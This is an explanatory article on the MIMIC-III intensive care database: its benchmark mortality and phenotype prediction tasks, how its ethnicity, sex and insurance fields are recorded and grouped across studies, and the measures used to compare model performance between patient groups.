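# Measuring racial, sex and insurance disparities in clinical prediction with the MIMIC-III critical care database

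## What is MIMIC-III, and how are prediction models built on it?

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a database of hospital records from intensive care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at MIT built it, and approved researchers can use it for free. Many train models on it that use a patient's measurements to estimate how likely the patient is to die or which diseases the patient has. Because the records also include ethnicity, sex and type of insurance, researchers can check whether a model that does well on average does worse for groups such as Black patients, women or people on public insurance.

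*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes three sources of records, none of them collected for research: the bedside record systems of the intensive care units (ICUs), the hospital's general electronic records, and the Social Security Administration's file of deaths. An earlier version, MIMIC-II, covered 2001 to 2008. In 2008 the hospital replaced one bedside system, CareVue, with another, MetaVision, so the same measurement can have two item numbers. MIMIC's documentation gives the example of heart rate, which is item 211 before the change and 220045 after it. A researcher who looks up only one of these numbers misses several years of patients.

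### Patients, admissions and ICU stays

Johnson and colleagues report 38,597 adult patients (aged 16 or over), with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays. (They once call the 53,423 hospital admissions by mistake, but their breakdown by care unit lists them as ICU stays.) The median age was 65.8 years, the median ICU stay was 2.1 days, and 55.9% of the adults were male. There were 5,748 in-hospital deaths, a mortality of 11.5% as a share of admissions rather than of patients or ICU stays. In-hospital mortality ranged from 4.6% in cardiac surgery recovery to 14.5% in the medical ICU.

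The database also holds 7,870 newborns. With them included, MIMIC's documentation counts 46,520 patients and 61,532 ICU stays.

MIMIC-III identifies each patient by a SUBJECT_ID, each hospital admission by a HADM_ID and each ICU stay by an ICUSTAY_ID. Each stay belongs to one admission and each admission to one patient, but a patient can have several admissions, and an admission can include several stays. The hospital's systems had no number for ICU stays, so the database's makers generated one. According to MIMIC's documentation, it joins all ICU admissions within 24 hours of each other. A patient who goes to an ordinary ward in the morning and returns to intensive care that night therefore has a single ICU stay.

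Comparisons between patient groups can depend on whether a study counts patients, admissions or stays. If it counts stays, a person with four stays has four times the weight of a person with one, although the four are hardly independent observations. MIMIC-III also records sex for each patient but ethnicity for each admission.

Each admission has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. The charted observations include vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, which nurses verified about once an hour. The database also contains records of medications and procedures, and about 2.08 million notes and reports, from nursing notes to discharge summaries. Diagnoses come from billing codes in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), which the hospital assigned to each admission as a whole, without a time of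 diagnosis.

Dates of death come from the hospital and, for people who died after leaving it, from Social Security. According to MIMIC's documentation, the Social Security data provide up to four years of follow-up for CareVue patients but only 90 days for MetaVision patients. This difference does not affect deaths before discharge, which is one practical reason to predict those.

### De-identification and access

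US privacy law (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA) lists eighteen kinds of identifying detail, including names, telephone numbers, addresses and dates. MIMIC-III's developers removed all of them from the structured data. For free text, they used software that searches for names and other identifiers using dictionaries and pattern matching.

Because a medical record is nearly useless without any sense of time, the makers shifted each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, so every stay now falls between 2100 and 2200. All of a patient's dates move by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between them. The shift also preserves the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season, but not the calendar year. A researcher can see that a patient died on the sixth day but not whether this happened in 2003 or 2007. The only hint of the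 period is which bedside record system was used.

Very old patients are easier to identify, so the makers of MIMIC-III hid the ages of everyone over 89. They set each of these patients' dates of birth to exactly 300 years before the first admission, so the patients will appear to be about 300 years old unless the analyst corrects for this. The group's true median age is 91.4.

The review boards of the hospital and of MIT approved the project and waived individual consent, on the grounds that it did not affect care and that the data no longer identified anyone. To get access, users must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement that forbids any attempt to identify patients, according to *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), the official page for the current version 1.4. Users apply through PhysioNet, the MIT-run platform that hosts the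 files. Students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference.

These conditions have tightened somewhat. PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) announced in July that users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries could no longer access certain controlled datasets, following a US Justice Department rule. In September it reminded users that they may not share MIMIC data with outside parties, so they cannot paste notes into an online language model unless the service verifiably retains nothing. The founding paper described approval as taking a week or more, but PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned in June of significant delays because of staffing changes.

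### What a prediction model does

A prediction model in this setting is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a patient's measurements and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. Ideally, the score can be read as a probability, so that about three in ten patients with a score of 0.3 on a mortality model die.

Training sets the weights. The computer runs the model on past patients with known outcomes and measures how wrong each score is with a loss function. A common choice is the cross-entropy. For a patient with outcome y (1 for death, 0 for survival) and risk score p it is

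−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If a patient died, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1. The computer then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

A flexible model can bring this loss very low by fitting chance patterns in the patients it trained on, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new patients. Researchers therefore divide the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as larger and smaller ones, and set the test data aside until the end. The performance figures in a paper normally come from the test data. Splitting by patient rather than by stay is sensible, because otherwise the same person can appear in more than one set.

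Acting on a score requires a decision threshold, above which the model flags the patient as high-risk. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, retrained a well-known MIMIC-III mortality model and applied the threshold of 0.5 used in its original code. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of about 0.86, meaning that it scored a random patient who died higher than a random patient who survived about 86% of the time. At this threshold, however, its recall, the share of deaths that it flagged, was only 25.5%. With a death rate of 11.56% in the test data, few patients reach a score of 0.5. The model classified 89.6% of all stays correctly, only slightly more than the 88.4% that a rule of never flagging anyone would have achieved.

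### The two benchmark tasks

The model that Röösli and colleagues examined comes from Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*. Their complaint was that researchers could not tell whether clinical models were improving, because every group chose its own patients and defined its own task. They published code that turns the raw database into fixed datasets for four tasks. Two of these recur in work on disparities. (The other two predict death within the next 24 hours and the remaining length of stay.)

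The in-hospital mortality task asks whether a patient will die before leaving the hospital, given the first 48 hours of an ICU stay. The inputs are 17 variables:

- blood pressure (three measures), heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation
- four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, which rates consciousness
- blood glucose, pH, the oxygen content of the air the patient breathes, and capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin)
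- height and weight

This model's inputs do not include ethnicity, sex or insurance. Researchers add those fields afterwards to break the test results down by group, so any gap between groups cannot come from the model using them directly.

Many of the values are missing. In the mortality data, Röösli and colleagues found no capillary refill measurement for 98% of stays and no height for 81%, while heart rate was missing for only 1.2%. Harutyunyan and colleagues fill each gap with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, a preset normal value, and they mark which values were filled in. They then compare two families of models. The simpler, logistic regression, uses 714 summary numbers per stay, such as the minimum and mean of each variable over different periods. The other, a neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes the stay hour by hour and carries information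 forward.

In the phenotype task, a model predicts which of 25 conditions a patient has. Twelve are acute (such as shock and pneumonia), eight are chronic and five are mixed. The correct answers come from billing codes, which Harutyunyan and colleagues group into broader disease categories. The codes have no timestamps, so they don't show when in the stay a condition began, and the model therefore receives data from the entire ICU stay before making a prediction. This makes the task closer to labelling a finished record than to forecasting. Performance varies widely between conditions, with an AUROC of 0.91 for stroke and related disease and 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure, the most common of the 25. The billing codes also show only what the hospital recorded, which may differ from what the patient had.

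Both tasks leave out a large part of the database:

| Step | ICU stays left |
|---|---|
| Whole database | 61,532 |
| Drop admissions with several ICU stays or a transfer between units, and patients under 18 | 42,276 |
| Phenotype task | 41,902 (35,621 training, 6,281 test) |
| Mortality task: also drop stays under 48 hours, of unknown length, or with no observations in the first 48 hours | 21,139 (17,903 training, 3,236 test) |

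The first exclusion removes all newborns. It also avoids having to guess which ICU stay a diagnosis belongs to when an admission includes two, since diagnoses are recorded by admission. The 48-hour rule halves what remains, as expected with a median stay of 2.1 days.

The mortality task excludes someone who died 30 hours after arrival, someone who recovered quickly and moved to a ward the next day, and someone who returned to intensive care later in the same admission. Of the 21,139 stays that remain, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death, compared with 11.5% of all adult admissions. If some groups die or leave early more often than others, excluding those stays will also shift the groups' death rates by different amounts, and the benchmark does not adjust for this.

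The test set is a fixed 15% of patients that appears to be randomly chosen, and Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside 15% of the training patients for validation. At the death rate Röösli and colleagues report, the 3,236 test stays would include about 374 deaths across all ethnic and insurance groups combined.

### Why researchers study disparities here

Researchers use MIMIC-III to study disparities largely because they can get the data. Hospitals seldom share patient records, and the page for *MIMIC-IV*, the successor database, attributes the wide use of MIMIC-III to its permissive access scheme. A second team can obtain the same records and check a claim about unequal performance, which it could not do with a private dataset. MIMIC-III also has vital signs, laboratory results, notes and diagnoses for the same patients, so researchers can test whether a gap in a model that uses notes also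 appears in one that uses blood pressure. The records include demographic fields too, though it is unclear how much these reveal about a person.

Shared code is the remaining reason. MIMIC-III's makers deliberately left out calculated quantities such as severity scores and instead opened a public repository of scripts, to which they invite users to contribute. The benchmark code also specifies which patients, inputs and data split to use. Without such code, two studies of "mortality in MIMIC-III" can easily cover different patients. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023), a later framework that covers several ICU databases, was motivated by the same problem: authors often claim the best results so far, but others struggle to reproduce their choice of patients and their data preparation.

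According to Röösli and colleagues, several dozen teams had reused the Harutyunyan pipeline by 2022 without reporting how the model performed for different groups. Studies that adopt the benchmark split also share the same test patients, so when two of them find the same gap, both results may reflect chance variation in the same few hundred deaths.

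## What do the ethnicity, sex and insurance fields record, and how do studies group them?

Dividing those few hundred test deaths by ethnicity, sex or payer (the type of insurance) leaves even fewer in each group. The table below gives Röösli and colleagues' counts for each group in the in-hospital mortality task, with training and test data combined. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the number of stays by the rounded mortality rate. Medicare is US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is for people on low incomes.

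| Group | Patients | ICU stays | In-hospital mortality | Deaths (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12,851 | 15,043 | 12.9% | 1,941 |
| Black | 1,480 | 2,016 | 9.2% | 185 |
| Hispanic | 568 | 679 | 8.1% | 55 |
| Asian | 437 | 492 | 13.8% | 68 |
| Other ethnicity | 2,758 | 2,909 | 18.7% | 544 |
| Female | 8,090 | 9,510 | 13.5% | 1,284 |
| Male | 10,004 | 11,629 | 13.0% | 1,512 |
| Medicare | 10,337 | 12,286 | 15.3% | 1,880 |
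| Medicaid | 1,489 | 1,813 | 10.3% | 187 |
| Private insurance | 5,601 | 6,326 | 10.2% | 645 |
| Other insurance | 667 | 714 | 11.6% | 83 |
| Age 18–29 | 782 | 873 | 5.6% | 49 |
| Age 30–49 | 2,680 | 3,171 | 9.3% | 295 |
| Age 50–69 | 6,636 | 7,921 | 11.1% | 879 |
| Age 70–89 | 7,043 | 8,065 | 16.5% | 1,331 |
| Age 90 and over | 953 | 1,109 | 21.8% | 242 |

(Röösli and colleagues print a total of 21,339 stays, but each breakdown adds up to 21,139, the benchmark's own figure.)

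The "other" ethnic group is larger than the Black, Hispanic and Asian groups combined, and it has the highest mortality of the five groups. Patients on Medicare die about one and a half times as often as patients on Medicaid or private insurance. These odd patterns have more to do with how the hospital filled in the fields and how researchers merged the values than with race or income.

### The ethnicity field

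According to MIMIC's documentation, the ethnicity, insurance, language, religion and marital status fields come from the hospital's database of admissions, discharges and transfers. The 1997 US federal standards, in force at the time, treated race and ethnicity as separate questions, with five racial categories and a yes-or-no question about being Hispanic or Latino. MIMIC-III records both in a single field, with one of 41 labels for each admission.

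Some ethnicity labels are races ("Asian"), some add a national origin ("Asian - Vietnamese", "White - Russian", "Hispanic/Latino - Dominican"), and one specifies a federally recognized tribe. Others, such as "Portuguese", "South American" and "Caribbean Island", indicate places of origin that fit no single federal category.

Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, counted the labels among 3,353 MIMIC-III patients who had a usable pulse recording and had told a nurse about their pain. They found 36 of the 41:

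| Label | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,389 | 71.25% |
| Black/African American | 289 | 8.62% |
| Other | 117 | 3.49% |
| Unknown/not specified | 109 | 3.25% |
| Unable to obtain | 101 | 3.01% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 94 | 2.80% |
| Asian | 35 | 1.04% |
| Patient declined to answer | 31 | 0.92% |
| 28 remaining labels together | 188 | 5.61% |

Three of these labels amount to "unknown", though their meanings differ slightly. Together they cover 241 patients, or 7.2%. A patient who declined to answer was presumably awake when asked, whereas "unable to obtain" could describe someone who arrived unconscious and alone. "Unknown/not specified" may only mean that nobody filled in the form.

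MIMIC-III records race and Hispanic ethnicity in a single field, so a Black patient from the Dominican Republic can have the label "Black" or "Hispanic" but not both. Röösli and colleagues state that their White group contains only non-Hispanic patients and that they coded Black and Asian patients as such regardless of Hispanic background. That rule makes sense for a database with separate fields for race and ethnicity, but in MIMIC-III nobody can tell whether a patient labeled "White" is also Hispanic.

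A patient's recorded ethnicity can also change between admissions. MIMIC's documentation notes that demographic values sometimes change this way, and calls it reasonable for marital status or religion but less so for ethnicity. MIMIC-IV has the same problem because, according to its documentation, the hospital records these details at each admission. One user posted about a MIMIC-IV patient who was listed as White, Asian, other and multiple race at different admissions.

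A study that counts admissions can put one person in two groups if that person's label differs between admissions. A study that counts patients has to choose one label for each, such as the first or the most frequent. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (Andrews, Shah and Cheng, 2023) merged records only if the patient number, sex, race and diagnosis all matched, so someone with two racial labels stays in the data as two entries.

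### Is it self-reported?

Several papers call the ethnicity data self-reported, including one by Röösli and colleagues, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), and *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021). MIMIC's documentation does not support this. It names the hospital database that the values came from, but not who supplied them or what question, if any, staff asked. The label for patients who declined to answer suggests that staff asked at least some patients.

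*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of admission notes, describes a similar combined field at other hospitals that staff filled by "self-report or registrar determination", so a clerk sometimes decided what to record. Nothing rules out the same practice for MIMIC-III, so Ding and colleagues' term, "administrative fields", is a safer description than "self-reported".

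The accuracy of the ethnicity field is hard to check directly because the patients are anonymous and no one can ask them. Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues (*Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases*, 2019) compared administrative records at a New York health system with patients' own answers on paper surveys. They proposed that patients record their own race and ethnicity to improve the data.

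The clinical notes are the closest thing MIMIC-III has to a second source on patients' race and ethnicity. For *C-REACT*, Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024) drew 17,281 sentences from the discharge summaries of 12,000 patients. Four annotators marked any mention of race, ethnicity, country of origin or language, and ten clinicians then assigned federal categories to the sentences. *C-REACT* describes structured race data in hospital records as often missing, inadequate or inaccurate, and offers its labels as a way to fill gaps in MIMIC-III.

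Clinical notes are only a limited check on the ethnicity field. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues deliberately favoured sentences with words such as "Latino" or "Black", yet only about 4,800 of the 17,281 sentences contained a relevant mention. The notes also reflect the clinician's view, and they warn that they cannot guarantee it came from the patient. If a clerk and a doctor both judged by appearance, their agreement would be weak evidence that the field is correct.

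### The sex field

The sex field holds one value per patient, male or female, and Röösli and colleagues found no missing values. MIMIC's documentation describes the field as the patient's "genotypical sex", which would literally mean that each patient's chromosomes had been examined.

The documentation mentions no such test, and intensive care doesn't normally involve one. A MIMIC-IV user who found the same phrase there asked publicly whether the values came from genotyping or from patients or staff. The user also noted that MIMIC-IV's emergency department table describes its version of the field as "administrative gender".

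The difference matters because a lone sex field in a medical record can mean several things. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, list three:

- sex assigned at birth, usually from a look at the newborn's genitals
- administrative gender, which the hospital uses for purposes such as billing
- gender identity, meaning how the person sees themselves

Albert and Delano argue that, before hospitals added separate fields for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed the sex on their record in the hope of more respectful treatment. The meaning of "F" can therefore depend on the year and on the hospital's rules for changing a patient's recorded sex. MIMIC-III's data end in 2012 and have no separate field for gender identity.

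Albert and Delano use "sex confusion" for the failure to work out what a dataset's sex field means, and "sex obsession" for the belief that sex assigned at birth is the variable that matters most. A third mistake is to switch between sex and gender when the data contain only one of them. As an example, they cite a Spanish study of COVID-19 that appears to have taken patients' sex from a demographic field and then explained its results partly by women's childcare duties and partly by ovarian hormones. None of the papers they found that applied machine learning to health records discussed how the sex data had been gathered.

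This probably matters little when comparing a model's performance on men and women. The three meanings coincide for most people, so a modest number of differently coded patients would hardly change a comparison of 8,090 women with 10,004 men. But the field gives no way to identify transgender and intersex patients, so no study of MIMIC-III's structured fields can show how well a model works for them.

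A gap between women and men is harder to explain than to measure. The value "female" does not reliably indicate a patient's oestrogen level, which, as Albert and Delano point out, falls after menopause. The median age of adults in MIMIC-III is 65.8, so most of the women are likely past menopause. The sex field also does not show whether staff treated a patient differently because she was a woman.

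### Insurance, and the age behind it

The insurance field has five values: Medicare, Medicaid, private, government and self-pay. MIMIC's documentation doesn't define them. "Government" presumably covers public programs other than Medicare and Medicaid, and self-pay patients have no insurer to bill, often because they were uninsured.

Few patients fall into these last two groups. Röösli and colleagues use four payer categories, and only 714 stays fall outside the three main ones. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a study of models that use clinical notes, drops the self-pay and government patients from its payer comparison because there were so few. Neither approach leaves an uninsured group to study, although the uninsured are an obvious concern in American health care.

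Studies use payer as a proxy for socioeconomic status because MIMIC-III has no field for income or education. Medicaid is a fair stand-in for low income, since people qualify by having one, but Medicare is not, because nearly everyone over 65 qualifies regardless of income, as do younger people with certain disabilities. Some older people with low incomes qualify for both programmes, but the field records only one payer per admission, so they may well be listed under Medicare.

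So comparing Medicare with private insurance largely means comparing older patients with younger ones, and mortality rises steeply with age, from 5.6% among patients aged 18 to 29 to 21.8% among those aged 90 and over. I used Röösli and colleagues' numbers to estimate roughly how much of the difference between the insurance groups age could explain. Mortality is 17.1% across the 9,174 stays of patients aged 70 and over, compared with 10.2% for younger patients.

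Suppose that all 9,174 of the older stays were on Medicare. The programme's other 3,112 stays would then belong to people under 70, and if those people died at the average rate for their age group, Medicare's mortality would be

(9,174 × 17.1% + 3,112 × 10.2%) / 12,286 ≈ 15.4%

The actual figure is 15.3%. For the remaining payers, whose patients would all be under 70, the expected figure is 10.2% and the actual figure is 10.3%. The assumptions are crude, since some people over 70 have private insurance and Medicare's younger patients are often disabled, but age alone is enough to produce the whole difference. Testing whether insurance matters therefore requires comparing patients of similar age.

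The near-identical mortality rates for Medicaid and private insurance, 10.3% and 10.2%, need the same caution. If Medicaid patients are younger on average, equal rates would mean that they die more often than privately insured patients of the same age. The table doesn't break payers down by age, so it can't show whether they do.

Payer also changes over time for reasons unrelated to a patient's means. Someone who turns 65 between two admissions may move from private insurance to Medicare. In 2006, midway through the data period, Massachusetts passed a law that required most residents to have insurance and expanded public and subsidised coverage. This very likely moved some patients out of self-pay. A low-income patient without insurance in 2003 could have had Medicaid or a subsidised plan in 2010, and it's unclear which of the five values the hospital used for subsidised plans.

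This is hard to check in MIMIC-III because the random date shift hides the calendar year. An analyst could compare the two bedside record systems, but the switch between them was in 2008, so the older system's patients came from both before and after the law. It is safest to assume that "Medicaid" and "self-pay" describe somewhat different people at the start and end of the data.

### Why the White share ranges from 71% to 85%

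Studies of the benchmark tasks report different shares of White patients, mostly because they use different denominators. Röösli and colleagues report 71%, Zhang and colleagues report 80.9% for the same mortality task, and Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, report 85% for their data. The last two studies included only patients with suitable clinical notes, which also changes the cohort slightly.

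*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* makes it possible to check this, because it splits the "other" patients in MIMIC-III into 2,186 whose race is unknown and 573 who match none of the main categories. The sum is 2,759, one more than Röösli and colleagues' "other" group, so the two studies evidently cover almost the same people. With 12,851 White patients in each case:

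- counting all 18,094 patients, 71.0% are White
- without the unknown patients, 80.8% are White
- without the 573 unmatched patients either, 83.8% are White

Zhang and colleagues drop patients of unknown ethnicity from their group comparisons but keep an "other" group, which they attribute to poorly labelled data. Amir and colleagues list only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, with 1,860, 226, 84 and 49 respectively in the mortality test set. White patients make up 83.8% of these, so the 85% in their text is slightly too high. The four groups total 2,219 of the 2,591 test patients, and the other 372 are not assigned to any ethnic group.

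Other studies group the labels differently. *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues, 2026) maps them onto five groups and puts patients of unknown ethnicity in "other". *EHR Safari* (Boag, Oladipo and Szolovits, 2022) keeps "not specified" as a separate group. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (2020) compares White with nonwhite patients and excludes anyone whose race is missing. *Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks* (2024) sorts labels by whether they contain the words White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, so "Portuguese" and "South American" end up in the leftover group.

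| Study | Ethnic groups | "Other" patients | Unknown patients | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other | In Other | In Other | 71% |
| Moulaeifard and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other | In Other | In Other | 72% |
| *Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation* | Four keywords, plus the rest | In the rest | In the rest | 70% of admissions |
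| Boag and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other, Not Specified | In Other | Own group | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other | Own group | Dropped | 81% |
| Amir and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | Dropped | Dropped | 85% |
| Andrews and colleagues | Race named in the label | Dropped | Dropped | – |
| *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach* | White, nonwhite | In nonwhite | Dropped | – |
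| *A comparison of approaches* | White, Black, Other | In Other, with Asian and Hispanic | In Other | – |
| Pfohl and colleagues | White, Other | In Other | In Other | – |

Studies that list the same exclusions can still keep different numbers of patients. Andrews and colleagues removed patients labelled unknown, other, multiple race, unable to obtain or declined, and kept 32,864. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), which follows their approach to recoding race, lists the same five exclusions but keeps 41,886. The keyword study seems to have mixed up admissions and patients. It describes 46,520 patients, of whom 32,950 are male and 41,325 "samples" are White, which would make 71% of patients male and 89% White. Both counts fit the database's 58,976 admissions much better, at 56% male and 70% White.

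How a study groups patients can reverse a comparison. In Röösli and colleagues' figures, mortality is 9.7% for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined and 12.9% for White patients. Adding the "other" patients to the first group, as a split between White patients and everyone else does, raises its mortality to 14.0%, above the White rate. A change this large in a comparison group's base rate can also shift a model's performance, so two papers that both report a White–nonwhite gap may be measuring different things.

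### Who are the "other" patients?

Röösli and colleagues describe their "other" group as patients of other races, such as American Indians and Pacific Islanders. If the split above is right, the hospital didn't know the race of about four in five of these patients, so the group's 18.7% mortality mostly reflects patients with missing race records.

A natural explanation is that staff never record a race for very sick patients. A patient who arrives unconscious can't report their race and may die before anyone asks again. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025), a study of late-reported race, treats a patient's race as unknown at a given time, because it may be reported later. The ethnicity field in MIMIC-III has no timestamp, so an analyst can't tell whether staff filled it in on arrival, later in the stay or never.

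There is a fair amount of indirect evidence for this explanation:

- In *A comparison of approaches*, 20.3% of the patients of unknown race died, against 14.0% of those who matched no category. The excess is concentrated in the missing records.
- Mundkur, Callaghan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Data to Evaluate the Impact of Race*, found the same pattern in the earlier MIMIC-II. The 1,580 patients without a known race had the highest 30-day mortality, 27.4%, and twice the odds of death of White patients after adjustment for other factors.
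- Boag and colleagues followed patients who had left hospital alive. Of the 2,860 with unspecified race, 14.7% died within a year, exactly the rate for the whole group. Once past the hospital stay, these patients were not unusual.
- The "other" patients in Röösli and colleagues' table have 1.05 stays each, compared with 1.17 for White patients and 1.36 for Black patients. The hospital had fewer chances to complete their records.
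- Ding and colleagues' patients had all been well enough to describe their pain, and only 7.2% of them had an unknown ethnicity. In the benchmark's mortality task it was about 12%.

No item on this list is decisive. Ding and colleagues, for instance, used only patients from the newer record system, and staff may have become better at paperwork. The main rival explanation is that patients transferred from other hospitals in an emergency could be both sicker and less well documented, without one causing the other. MIMIC-III records where each patient came from before admission, so a researcher could compare transferred patients with the rest. On balance, severe illness seems likely to be at least part of the reason.

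Race is also missing from more recent data. In *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, a study of one centre's intensive care patients in 2019 and 2020, race was "unknown" for 13% of 9,083 encounters.

Dropping these patients therefore changes the mortality figures. Removing the whole "other" group from the mortality task takes out 14% of the stays but 19% of the deaths, which lowers overall mortality from 13.2% to 12.4%. The effect on comparisons between groups depends on the missing patients' ethnicities. If they had the same ethnic mix as everyone else, putting them back would raise Black mortality from 9.2% to about 10.5% and White mortality from 12.9% to about 13.7%, and the difference between the two would shrink only slightly. If the hospital more often failed to record race for dying patients who were Black or Hispanic, for example, the true rates for those groups would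 be higher than the table shows, possibly much higher. The Hispanic rate is especially sensitive to missing records because it is based on only about 55 recorded deaths.

Keeping the patients in a group called "other" also has a drawback. Researchers can learn little about any actual community from a result for that group, and a hospital can't use it to find out which patients its model fails. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which estimates how sick patients must be before doctors admit them, leaves "other" out of its racial comparison because the category isn't specific enough. Boag and colleagues' separate "not specified" group seems the better compromise, because it keeps the deaths in the analysis without presenting missing information as an ethnicity.

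### Mortality in the named groups

White patients in the mortality task die more often than Black or Hispanic patients. Age may explain some of the difference, as it does for Medicare, but perhaps not all of it. Mundkur and colleagues found that, after adjustment for other variables, Black patients in MIMIC-II had 0.62 times the odds of dying within 30 days compared with White patients (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.77). The ratio for Asian patients was 0.64, with a wider interval (0.44 to 0.93) because there were only 363 of them. In the benchmark, however, the unadjusted death rate is higher for Asian patients than for White patients, so the ranking depends on the outcome, the cohort and the adjustment.

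These figures describe only people who reached intensive care, and the level of risk at which patients are admitted may differ between groups. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* fits a model to data on MIMIC patients, starting before hospital admission, and estimates the risk of death above which each group enters the ICU. This threshold is 3.9% for Black patients, 4.7% for White patients and 6.4% for Asian patients. If doctors admit Black patients at a lower risk, a smaller share of those admitted will die, regardless of how healthy Black Bostonians are in general. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a good reason not to treat ICU mortality as a measure of a community's health.

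Deaths after discharge are recorded even less reliably. Boag and colleagues found that one-year mortality appeared slightly higher for White patients (15.5%) than for Black patients (15.2%). They attribute this to the Social Security data, which they believe missed more deaths among Black patients. A model trained on those records would underestimate Black patients' risk.

### What broad labels hide

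Merging 41 labels into four or five groups also discards detail. "Asian" combines patients with Chinese, Indian, Cambodian and Filipino backgrounds. "Black" includes both African Americans and immigrants from Haiti and Cape Verde, who may differ in first language, medical history and insurance. "White" includes a Russian label, and an elderly Russian speaker may need an interpreter, as a Vietnamese speaker may. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues note more generally that the federal categories are often too coarse to show important differences between subgroups.

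Grouping ambiguous labels is partly a matter of judgment. Andrews and colleagues count "South American" as Latino. The study of doubt in admission notes groups Portuguese patients with minorities, though another analyst might reasonably call them White. These decisions affect few people, but they make a noticeable difference to the smaller groups.

MIMIC-III has too few patients under its rarer ethnicity labels for studies to group patients much more finely. In Ding and colleagues' sample, the 28 rarest labels cover 188 patients in total, fewer than seven each on average. The database has a Haitian label, for example, but hardly enough patients under it to test whether a model performs poorly for them. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, has more records under such detailed labels. Brown University's tally lists 3,863 entries for Puerto Rican, 3,526 for Chinese, 2,520 for Dominican and 2,357 for Cape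 Verdean.

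## How is a difference in performance between groups measured?

Researchers compute the same performance measure for each group and take the difference. The choice of measure affects the size of the gap and sometimes which group has the worse result. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from differences in the groups' base rates, the share of each group that dies or has the disease.

### The measures

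Five of the usual measures need a decision threshold, which sorts patients into true positives (TP, flagged and died), false positives (FP, flagged but survived), false negatives (FN, not flagged but died) and true negatives (TN, not flagged and survived). The last three measures in the table use the risk scores directly. In the phenotype task, the outcome is having the condition instead of dying.

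| Measure | Value for one group | What it means for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | How likely the model is to flag a patient who will die |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | How likely a survivor is to escape a false alarm |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all patients | How likely the model is to flag a patient, whatever happens later |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How likely a flagged patient is to die |
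| Zero-one loss | (FP + FN) / all patients | How likely the model is to be wrong about a patient |
| AUROC | P(score of a patient who dies > score of a survivor) | How reliably the model puts dying patients ahead of survivors in the same group |
| Precision-recall area (AUPRC) | Area under the curve of precision against recall | How few survivors rank above the patients who die |
| Calibration-in-the-large | Mean predicted risk − observed rate | How much too high or too low the group's scores are on average |

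The recall gap is one group's recall minus the other's, and the gaps in the other measures are calculated the same way. Zhang and colleagues call the difference in the share flagged the parity gap. Many papers instead report the false negative rate (1 − recall) and the false positive rate (1 − specificity), which give gaps of the same size. A recall gap of zero is also called "equal opportunity". "Equalized odds" means no gap in either recall or specificity, and "demographic parity" or "statistical parity" means no parity gap.

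To calculate a group's precision-recall area, researchers rank its patients from highest score to lowest. For each patient who dies, they find the share who die among that patient and everyone ranked higher. The area is the average of these shares.

Calibration-in-the-large is simple but coarse. For the benchmark's test patients, Röösli and colleagues found a mean predicted risk of 10.4% and a death rate of 11.6%, a difference of −1.2 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that scores healthy patients too high and very sick ones too low can still come out at zero. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* adds a finer measure, which estimates the actual outcome rate at each score and averages the squared difference between the two. (Its signed version subtracts the prediction from the outcome, so there a positive number means that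 the model underestimates risk.)

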